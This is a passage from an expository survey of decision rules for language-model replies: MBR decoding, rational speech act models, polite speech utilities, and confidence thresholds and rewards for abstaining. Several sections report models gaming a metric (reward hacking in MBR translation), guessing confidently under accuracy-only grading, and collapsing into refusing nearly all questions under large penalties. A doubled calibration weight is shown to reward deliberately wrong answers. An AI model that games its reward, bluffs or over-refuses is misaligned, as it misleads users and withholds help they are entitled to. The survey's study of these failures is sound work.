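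A program can't list every possible reply, so it samples some and uses them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the right reply. With 256 samples, comparing each one with all 256 takes 65,536 comparisons.

The best reply may not be among the samples. Tomov and colleagues convert replies into simpler objects, such as numbers or sets of answers, and compute the best object directly. One of their questions is which ocean borders the USA. Suppose three samples answer "Pacific and Atlantic", "Atlantic and Arctic" and "Pacific and Arctic", and the loss is the number of oceans on which two answers disagree. Each sample matches itself and differs from the other two by 2, so its average loss is 4/3. An answer that lists all three oceans differs from every sample by 1, so it is the best answer. It is also correct, though none of the samples gave it. In general, an answer that lists exactly the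 items found in at least half the samples minimises this loss. In tests on question answering, summaries and translation, answers built this way beat beam search.

### When a compromise wins

Combining answers works for a list of oceans, but a mixture of two good replies can be worse than either. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, a customer's router keeps failing, and the model is instructed to write either a list of steps or an email asking for a replacement, but not both. MBR selected a reply that contained a little of each.

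For example, suppose the steps have probability 0.4, the email 0.5 and the mixture 0.1. The steps and the email have a similarity of 0.1, and the mixture has a similarity of 0.6 to each. The expected utilities are 0.51 for the steps, 0.60 for the email and 0.64 for the mixture, so the rule selects the mixture, which breaks the instruction. If the rule counts any similarity below 0.7 as zero, the expected utilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and it selects the email.

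To measure how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues built sets of possible replies for 3,000 prompts. Each set contained several kinds of reply, such as statements and questions, or lists and tables. They checked whether MBR's choice from the whole set was also its choice among replies of the same kind. This was true in only 36.3% of cases with BERTScore, which compares a network's representations of the words, and in 48.3% with BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings. Whether the rest were mistakes depends on the purpose. The researchers assume that a speaker first decides what kind of thing to say, but they accept that a reply such as "it could be either" is sometimes appropriate.

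They tested three remedies: the cut-off described above, choosing only from the largest group of similar replies, and giving more weight to comparisons between replies of the same kind. A judge model compared the results with replies by older OpenAI models, and these are the shares of comparisons won:

| Benchmark | Plain MBR | Cut-off | Largest group | Weighting by kind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
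| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The rise from 76.3% to 90.0% is by far the largest of the nine differences, but it amounts to about 11 more wins, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions. The cut-off slightly lowered the score on the other two tests. The researchers' explanation predicts larger gains on prompts that allow more varied replies, but they checked and found no clear trend.

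### Averaging over what the situation calls for

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, point out that it is often hard to define a utility between two texts. They instead score each reply against a short list of possibilities. A tutor's reply to a confused student, for example, could give a hint or tell the student the answer, and good teachers disagree about which is better. If ω stands for a teaching strategy, the rule picks the reply *y* with the highest value of

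Σ P(ω | conversation) × u(*y*, ω), summed over all strategies ω

They compared this with a cautious rule that maximises the utility under the worst plausible strategy. Suppose hinting is the right strategy with probability 0.7 and telling with probability 0.3. A good hint has utility 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, while a bland reply has 0.4 in both. Averaging favours the hint, because its expected utility is 0.69 and the bland reply's is 0.4. The cautious rule favours the bland reply, because the hint's utility is only 0.2 in the worst case.

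The experiment had the same outcome. The researchers sampled 32 replies from a tutoring model. One network scored them for the decision rule, and a different network evaluated the chosen replies. The average reward was 0.858 for an ordinary sampled reply, 0.892 with averaging and 0.809 with the cautious rule. More than half the time, the plausible strategies included making generic remarks and giving the answer, and the cautious rule optimised for those.

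The second task was writing reviews of scientific papers, where the unknown was the score a paper deserved. Averaging raised one model's rating for useful suggestions from 1.92 to 2.26 on a four-point scale, and the cautious rule raised it to 2.13. The baseline was a single sample, so part of these gains may come just from letting a judge choose among many samples. Replacing the predicted scores with much more accurate ones based on human reviews hardly changed the quality of the chosen reviews.

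### A standard made from the model's own samples

MBR should average over the replies that are in fact right. As *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) explains, nobody knows that distribution, so MBR uses the model's own distribution instead. An error that is widespread among the model's replies therefore wins. Suppose 60% of the sampled replies about the mushroom call it safe, each in different words, and 40% warn that it may be a death cap. If similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them, a reply that calls it safe scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and a warning scores 0.42. MBR then picks a reply that calls the mushroom safe, without accounting for the harm of a poisoning.

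Disagreement among samples is still informative. Tomov and colleagues prove that the lowest average distance from any answer to the samples can't exceed the true answer's average distance to them, because the true answer is one of the candidates for the minimum. So if even the best consensus answer is far from the samples on average, the samples must be far from the truth on average. But agreement doesn't show that the samples are right, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a minimum distance of zero.

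A program that searches hundreds of candidates for the highest similarity score also tends to find ones the measure overrates. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) includes a German translation chosen with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. The translation contains "postponieren", the English verb "postpone" with a German ending. The chrF score rose from 52.8 to 54.2, while the score from COMET, a network trained on human ratings of translations, fell from 77.3 to 76.3.

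Over a whole English–German test set, choosing translations by COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, by 0.5. Choosing by BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 and lowered BLEU by 1.4. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward improves but quality may not.

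But some of the gains are real. Choosing by COMET also raised BLEURT by 3.3 points and chrF by 0.5, and the 2024 paper cites studies in which human raters preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Soetedjo and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only the strongest patterns in the table of similarities, which works better for neural measures than for those that count shared text. A designer can also evaluate the translations with a measure that the decoding rule did not use.

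### Speaking so that a listener understands

MBR does not measure whether anyone would understand the chosen reply. In the rational speech act model, a theory of how people speak and listen, a word is useful if the listener would understand what the speaker means by it. The online textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* illustrates the theory with a game. A speaker and a listener see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

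The model starts from a literal listener, who picks at random among the objects that a word fits. Let L(*o* | *u*) be the probability that this listener picks object *o* after hearing word *u*, and let C(*u*) be the effort of saying it. The word's utility is

U(*u*; *o*) = ln L(*o* | *u*) − C(*u*)

and the speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to exp(α × U(*u*; *o*)), where α measures the speaker's rationality.

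Suppose the speaker means the blue circle, every word takes the same effort, and α is 1. "Circle" fits only one object, so the listener picks it with probability 1 and the utility is ln 1 = 0. "Blue" fits two, so the probability is 1/2 and the utility is −0.69. The exponentials are 1 and 0.5, so the speaker says "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows:

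| Object meant | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first term of the utility is minus the log loss of the listener's guess about the world, rather than of a guess about the next token in a text. The speaker's probabilities follow the same formula as those produced by rewarding spread in sampling, with α as the inverse of the weight on entropy. At α = 4, the speaker says "circle" 94% of the time. The randomness describes people who don't always find the best word, whereas a designer who only wanted the listener to pick the right object would always use "circle".

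Effort can reverse the speaker's preference for "circle". If "circle" takes 0.5 more effort than "blue", the speaker at α = 1 says "circle" 55% of the time. If the difference is more than 0.69, "blue" becomes the more likely word.

After hearing "blue", a literal listener gives the two blue objects equal probability. A more sophisticated listener reasons that this speaker could have said "circle" if they meant the circle, and so gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

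The basic model has trouble explaining why people often say more than they need to, which *When redundancy is useful* (2019) describes as a puzzle for rational accounts of language. In the game, "green" already identifies the green square, so adding "square" would take effort and give no information. The paper's solution is to let words fit objects to a degree. Suppose each word has a fit of 0.9 for objects it describes and 0.1 for others, and that the fits of two words multiply. The literal listener then picks the green square with probability 0.82 after "green" and 0.89 after "green square", so the second word is worth saying if it takes little effort.

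Irony is harder, because the basic model can never assign a meaning that the words literally exclude. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard. The literal listener gives "terrible" a probability of zero, so a speaker who means "terrible" never says "amazing", and a listener who reasons about that speaker never infers "terrible". The paper solves this by adding a variable for the speaker's strategy, such as literal speech, irony or exaggeration, and each strategy has its own rule for what words can mean.

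### Being kind and seeming kind

Being understood is not all that people want from their words. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, study a speaker who must tell a friend what a poem was like. They rate poems from zero to three hearts and give each statement *w* the utility

U(*w*) = *a* × U_inf(*w*) + *b* × U_soc(*w*) + *c* × U_pres(*w*) − C(*w*)

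The informational term U_inf is the log-probability that the listener infers the true rating. The social term U_soc is the rating, in hearts, that the listener expects after hearing the statement, because a high rating is pleasant to hear. The presentational term U_pres is the log-probability that the listener thinks the speaker has the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to display.

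A listener who hears that a poem is "terrible" might give zero hearts a probability of 0.9 and expect 0.1 hearts, while one who hears "amazing" might give zero hearts a probability of 0.02 and expect 2.8. If the poem deserves zero hearts and the utility has only the first two terms, with weights that add up to 1, "terrible" is the better choice when the informational weight is above about 0.41, and "amazing" is better when it is below. If "amazing" ruled out zero hearts, its informational utility would be minus infinity, and no amount of kindness could make it the better choice at any informational weight above zero.

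To test the full formula, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what a speaker would say about good and bad performances when trying to be informative, kind or both. The participants chose from eight statements, such as "It was terrible" and "It wasn't bad". For a speaker trying to be both informative and kind about a bad performance, participants tended to choose negated statements such as "It wasn't terrible". The model reproduced this preference only when it included all three terms.

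| Goal given to the speaker | Informational weight | Social weight | Presentational weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The presentational weights are large even though the instructions never mentioned appearances. But the table doesn't show that appearances matter more than information, because the terms have different units. Counting half-hearts instead of hearts would halve the social weight relative to the others without changing any choice. The full model explained 97% of the variation in answers, and a model without the presentational term explained 92%. That difference comes mainly from cases such as the bad poem, so the evidence for the presentational term is narrower than the overall fit suggests. Participants also predicted what somebody else would say, rather than speaking to the poet themselves.

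### Which effort people save

In these models, the effort of a statement is often just its length. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) compared length with other measures of effort, using transcripts of real conversations. They cut 309 sentences after the main verb and had GPT-4o write alternative endings, some with the same meaning as the original and some that were merely plausible. For each measure, they then checked how often the ending the speaker had used was the one with the least effort.

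One measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model (here GPT-2) assigns to the ending. Two others measured how unevenly surprisal is spread, because some theories hold that speakers avoid sudden bursts of information.

| Measure of cost | Lowest among endings with the same meaning | Lowest among all plausible endings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Surprisal | 53.4% | 15.2% |
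| Unevenness from word to word | 34.1% | 16.2% |
| Unevenness over the whole sentence | 24.1% | 19.3% |
| Length in words | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| Chance | 16.5% | 7.2% |

When the meaning was fixed, surprisal predicted people's choices best, and length made no difference in a separate analysis that compared endings in pairs. Utting and colleagues conclude that speakers save their own effort by using familiar word sequences, which take less control to produce.

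The finding that people say things to which a language model gives high probability may partly show only that the model predicts well, since it is trained to give high probability to what people say. The study also treated all endings with the same meaning as equally easy to understand and did not model the listener, so it offers evidence about what people count as effort but not about how much clarity they would give up to save effort.

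### Whether people speak and listen this way

The best-known evidence for the rational speech act model is a 2012 experiment by Frank and Goodman, who used games like the one with the blue circle. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with listeners' choices. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) examined where this correlation came from. In about a third of the trials the word fitted only one object, and in about 40% no reasoning could have resolved the ambiguity. Only about 17% of trials had a single answer that a listener could reach by thinking about the speaker's alternatives.

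Sikos and colleagues ran three new experiments and compared the model with a simpler one, in which listeners use only the literal meaning and how noticeable each object is. The simpler model fitted equally well. They also discuss mixed results from a replication of the original study. Participants saw a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. Given the word "green", they chose the green circle 64% of the time, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts the green circle for "circle", but participants chose the blue circle, the most noticeable object, 65% of the time.

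This counts against the theory of listeners more than the theory of speakers. Speakers in these games did choose informative words, and in the 2012 experiment their choices correlated at 0.98 with the model's predictions. But a speaker shouldn't rely on listeners to work out why it used one word rather than another.

*The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (Yun, Stacy and Gao, 2021) challenges the speaker's half with a different experiment. Students played a game on a grid with a partner that was in fact a program. The student knew which of five objects was the target and could either walk to it or name one feature, such as "circle". Sometimes a barrier made another circle hard for the partner to reach. The partner could then infer that "circle" meant the target, because the student would have walked to the other circle instead of signaling. In the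 simpler trials with this layout, students sent the best signal 91.4% of the time, while a version of the rational speech act speaker never sent it.

That version failed because its built-in listener was equally likely to choose either circle, regardless of who could reach it more easily. The model's speaker therefore expected "circle" to send the partner on a long walk half the time. A better listener might fix this, but the result shows that a model of speaking depends on an accurate model of the listener. In a harder set of trials, the barrier made no significant difference to the students' signals.

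### What a language model would need

The speaker in these games already knows which object it means. A chat model has only a distribution over replies, so a designer has to supply the meaning. One way is to first choose what to convey based on its consequences, then choose words that convey it. In the mushroom example, the best message is to ask an expert, which has a value of 0.8. A designer could not have selected that message by clarity alone, because "Yes, enjoy" is also perfectly clear.

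The two decisions are not fully separable, because some misunderstandings are worse than others. Suppose the model writes "It's probably fine, but I'm not certain", and 70% of users go to an expert while 30% eat the mushroom. The expected utility is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−9.1) = −2.2. If the 30% threw the mushroom away instead, it would be 0.56. The informational utility is ln 0.7 = −0.36 in both cases, because it depends only on how often the listener gets the right meaning. Averaging the value of what listeners do, as Yun and colleagues' formula for the speaker does, is better. Under that average, "Have an expert look at it before you eat any" scores 0.70 if perhaps 1% of users would ignore it.

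The 30% and the 1% have to come from a model of the listener. The original theory required researchers to specify by hand which words fit which objects. Monroe and Potts, in *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, set out to learn this from data instead. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* describes networks trained to communicate successfully with an internal model of a listener. In two kinds of communication game, these networks quickly produced effective and concise descriptions.

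For a chat model, the obvious simulated listener is another language model, but this can repeat the weakness of MBR. Two models with similar training may understand a phrase that confuses people. If they train together, they could develop a private code, like the Fibonacci number hidden in the decimals of 55. Only tests with human readers can show whether the simulated listener is realistic, and the results of Sikos and colleagues suggest that it should be fairly literal.

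Including effort in a language model's utility also needs a new justification. People save effort because speaking is work, whereas producing a few extra words takes a language model very little work. Yet a model trained on human text picks up the habits that people formed to save effort. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues write the speaker's probabilities as L(*o* | *u*)^α × P(*u*), rescaled to sum to 1, where P(*u*) is how common the word is in that context. A language model could supply P(*u*). If it gave "blue" a probability of 0.4 and "circle" 0.1, then at α = 1 the speaker would use "blue" twice as often as "circle" for the blue circle, even though a literal listener who hears "blue" picks the wrong object half the time.

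The reader's effort is a better reason for brevity. *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) describes relevance theory, a rival account in which a remark is relevant to the extent that it improves the hearer's picture of the world for little processing effort. For example, Peter offers Mary coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energising drinks at that time of day. Her reply takes more work to interpret than "no", but Peter also learns from it not to offer cola. A designer could likewise subtract utility for the reader's time and add utility for everything useful that the reader learns. In the mushroom example, a user who understands the advice is better off by 9.9 units of utility than one who eats the mushroom, so a sentence that prevents one such misreading in a hundred is worth 0.099 units. The model should add the sentence if reading it reduces the user's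 utility by less than that.

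## Utility as being right, with a price for errors and for silence

A reply can be perfectly clear and still be false. When a user asks a factual question, the outcomes are easy to name: the reply is right, it is wrong, or it amounts to "I don't know". Let *R*, *W* and *S* be the utilities of a right answer, a wrong answer and silence, and let *q* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering has an expected utility of *qR* + (1 − *q*)*W*, so it beats silence when

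*q* > (*S* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

The fraction on the right is a confidence threshold, *t*, so the decision to answer depends on a single number that the designer has to choose.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", and the threshold for answering is 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 times, so its expected score is about 1/365, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance.

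Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading that gives no credit for abstaining sustains confident errors. Pretraining produces some of these errors because a model can't infer certain facts, such as a person's birthday, from patterns in text that doesn't mention them. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could replace these errors with "I don't know", but developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and guessing raises those scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining.

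The *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Although o4-mini is slightly more accurate, it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. When the instructions explained the grading, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

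Guessing provably maximises this score. It is harder to establish that benchmark scores are the main reason errors persist, because that is a claim about how developers work. Training experiments do show that the incentive is effective. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 otherwise soon stopped abstaining altogether, while its accuracy rose. Better models won't remove the incentive, because some questions are unanswerable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

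### A price for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. The expected utility of answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *q* exceeds *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Value of answering if *q* = 0.6 | If *q* = 0.8 | If *q* = 0.95 |
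|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula yields 3, which is also the figure in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds. The threshold of 0.999 in the mushroom example corresponds to a penalty of 999.

A designer can also reward abstaining instead of penalising errors, by scoring a right answer 1, abstaining *t* and an error 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version, so both versions lead to the same decisions.

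Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the threshold rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the benchmarks developers already use should state the threshold in each question's instructions. A single model can then do best at every penalty, whereas with a hidden threshold a cautious model does best at some penalties and a bold one at others.

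### Training with a fixed price

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward *r* for choosing "I Don't Know". Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than choosing "I Don't Know" only when the probability of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

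| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: wrong | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: wrong | Qwen 4B: abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

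Before training, Qwen was right on 65.4% of questions, wrong on 27.3% and abstained on 7.3%. Training with a reward of 0.3 lowered the shares of wrong and right answers by about 17 points each. The utility used in training rose from 0.40 to 0.50 per question, but a benchmark that counts only right answers would show a large loss. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

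Granite's results are less encouraging. Before training, it was right on 46.8% of questions when it had to answer. As the threshold passed that figure, it switched from answering nearly every question to abstaining on most. Its abstentions seem to have depended on its average accuracy rather than on its chance of being right on each question.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly answered 70.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. At that accuracy, answering every problem scores the same as abstaining on every problem when the penalty for an error is 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34 times the reward for a correct answer. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% and 3% of new problems in two runs. After training with four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts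 before training. The best policy at the higher penalty is still to answer any problem with a chance of success above about 0.90.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers an explanation for such collapses. It treats the probability of answering, *p*, as a logistic function of a learned score. If answering everything loses on average, training lowers that score. The function's slope is *p*(1 − *p*), so it falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01. The training signal that could teach the model to answer selectively and the pull of the penalty for moving away from the original model both shrink with the slope.

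The opposite failure occurs when a model almost never abstains before training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time, so there were few abstentions to reward during training, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added an earlier stage that taught Granite to abstain, using medical questions with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version was right on 35% of the mathematics problems and wrong on 26%, compared with 66% and 34% for the version that never abstained. Right answers fell by 31 percentage points and errors by 8, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 3.9 times the reward for a right answer.

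Some methods adjust the reward for abstaining during training. For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets this reward separately for each question and lowers it when the model refuses more often than its estimated ability warrants. This may keep the model from collapsing into refusal, but the reward then depends on the model's ability and no longer measures what abstaining is worth to the user.

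### Thresholds stated in the prompt

A fixed penalty builds one attitude to risk into the model. A stated threshold would be more flexible if models followed it. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9, each scored worse than a program that always abstains.

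Smaller models hardly respond to the stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, the model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the stakes.

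Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models continued to abstain rarely as the stated penalties rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

Wording can matter more than the stakes in larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models answered four-option questions and were told to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o abstained too often. Moon notes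 that it declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random pick among four options is right 25% of the time.

Earlier attempts to train models to follow a stated threshold had failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a common step in reinforcement learning. The training program samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one reply is wrong and three abstain. The rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0 at *t* = 0.5, and −9, 0, 0 and 0 at *t* = 0.9. After the division, the wrong reply gets −1.73 in both cases, so the difference between the two penalties is lost. Without the division, it would get −0.75 at *t* = 0.5 and −6.75 at *t* = 0.9.

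He et al. dropped the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep very large penalties from destabilising training. This doesn't change the best decision, because all three utilities shrink together. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Three comparison methods hardly responded to the threshold.

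Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer, and the results show how fragile this skill can be. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Training at four thresholds corrected this reversal. In both versions, however, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75 raised the share of questions answered from 1% and 5% to about 93%.

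### Whether the model knows its chances

A threshold is only as useful as the model's estimate of *q*. The model from He and colleagues still fell short of the 0.9 target on average, and it did worst on obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, its accuracy on answered questions fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 0.38, out of a possible 0.45. A larger model with 30 billion parameters did little better, at 0.37.

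One reply is to estimate *q* separately and apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then adjusted the probabilities to match how often such answers had been right. A program that gave an answer only when its adjusted probability was above the threshold answered 46% of questions at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. But when Moon adjusted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied them to a set on more obscure subjects, the program answered 29% of questions at 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining, so the adjustment has to suit the questions people will ask.

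Another reply is to train the model to state its confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a suitable reward from the threshold penalties. If the model states a confidence *c*, its output counts as an answer at every threshold below *c* and as silence at every threshold above it. Averaging the rewards over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − *t*), gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when *c* = *q*, where it equals *q*², so the model gains from being right more often and from reporting its chances honestly.

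Small changes to the reward can spoil this. If the designer doubles the weight on calibration, the reward becomes 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −2*c*² for a wrong one. An honest report then has an expected reward of *q*(2*q* − 1), which is negative when *q* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using reading questions from which they had removed some of the source texts. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with the sound reward and 9.6% with the doubled one.

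### What three outcomes leave out

No single penalty suits both a quiz and a question about a drug dose. If a right dose has utility 1, silence 0 and a wrong dose −99, the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.99. If the caller cannot reach anyone else and silence has utility −20, that threshold falls to 0.79. The *Nature* paper notes that OpenAI specifies only a ranking, with a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, which is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 1. Stating the threshold in the prompt lets the same model serve both purposes, but someone must still choose it, and a user who asks about a dose is unlikely to do so. A single penalty also treats a dose that is 1% too high like one that is ten times too high. Kalai and colleagues concede that the three categories are incomplete and defend them as a practical improvement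 on two.

Scoring a long answer as a whole causes a different problem. Suppose a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so if any falsehood makes the whole text an error, a model with a threshold of 0.75 should write nothing. If each claim is scored separately, its expected score is (0.95 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.8, so the model should include them all. Scoring claims separately also rewards leaving out a doubtful detail. But it requires someone to divide the text into claims and decide how much each matters, and it rewards padding with safe trivialities unless they score little. A vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday, is more useful than silence and less useful than the date, but a scheme with only three outcomes can't give it an intermediate score. Tan and colleagues leave partial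 credit to future work.

These methods also need a way to check answers. The training experiments all used questions with an answer key, but requests for advice, plans or drafts usually have no answer key. WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 paper that is built from real users' requests, and the only one without right-or-wrong grading. A language model grades its responses against a rubric, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such a grader may accept a bluff. For most requests for advice, plans or drafts, the utility has to come from human preferences instead, although advice often contains factual claims that the threshold rule could still cover.

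### From the whole answer to the first word

A utility for whole answers also assigns each word the expected utility of the answers it leads to, as with "Yes" in the mushroom example. If "The" always leads to an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, and "I" always leads to "I don't know", then at a threshold of 0.75 "The" has an expected utility of −0.6 and "I" has a utility of 0.

When a model replies directly, its first word usually does settle whether it answers or abstains. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its highest score for a token that opens an admission of ignorance with its highest score for any other token. This comparison correctly predicted whether the full reply would answer or abstain in 97.6%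 of cases. The scores favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The models had better information about whether to answer than their first words reflected. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the parts of each network that most affected this choice. The classifier was right about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' first-token preference. It also cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. The study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which the threshold rule is also meant to prevent.

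When a model reasons before it answers, the token that determines its answer comes after the reasoning. In Jha and colleagues' medical test, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose a letter for one of four answers or for "I Don't Know". Starting the reasoning with "The" did not commit it to any option. When the reward for abstaining was 0.3, choosing an answer had an expected reward of 2*q* − 1, where *q* was the model's chance of being right, so the model should have chosen an answer only when *q* was above 0.65.

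## Eliciting utilities from people and checking them against results

Without an answer key, a designer has to learn from people how good the outcomes are. In the mushroom example, the −100 for being poisoned was an assumption. Decision theorists have a method for measuring such values instead of assuming them.

### The standard gamble

The method gives the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For any outcome in between, an interviewer offers the person a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that brings the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The interviewer changes *p* until the person has no preference between the two. If this happens at *p* = 0.8, the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the outcome also has utility 0.8. The resulting utilities show how far apart the outcomes are in value to the person, as well as their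 order.

In the mushroom example, eating safely has utility 1, not eating has utility 0, and being poisoned, the worst outcome, has an unknown utility U. If a user is indifferent between not eating and a gamble that ends in a safe meal with probability *p* and otherwise in poisoning, then 0 = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × U, so U = −*p*/(1 − *p*).

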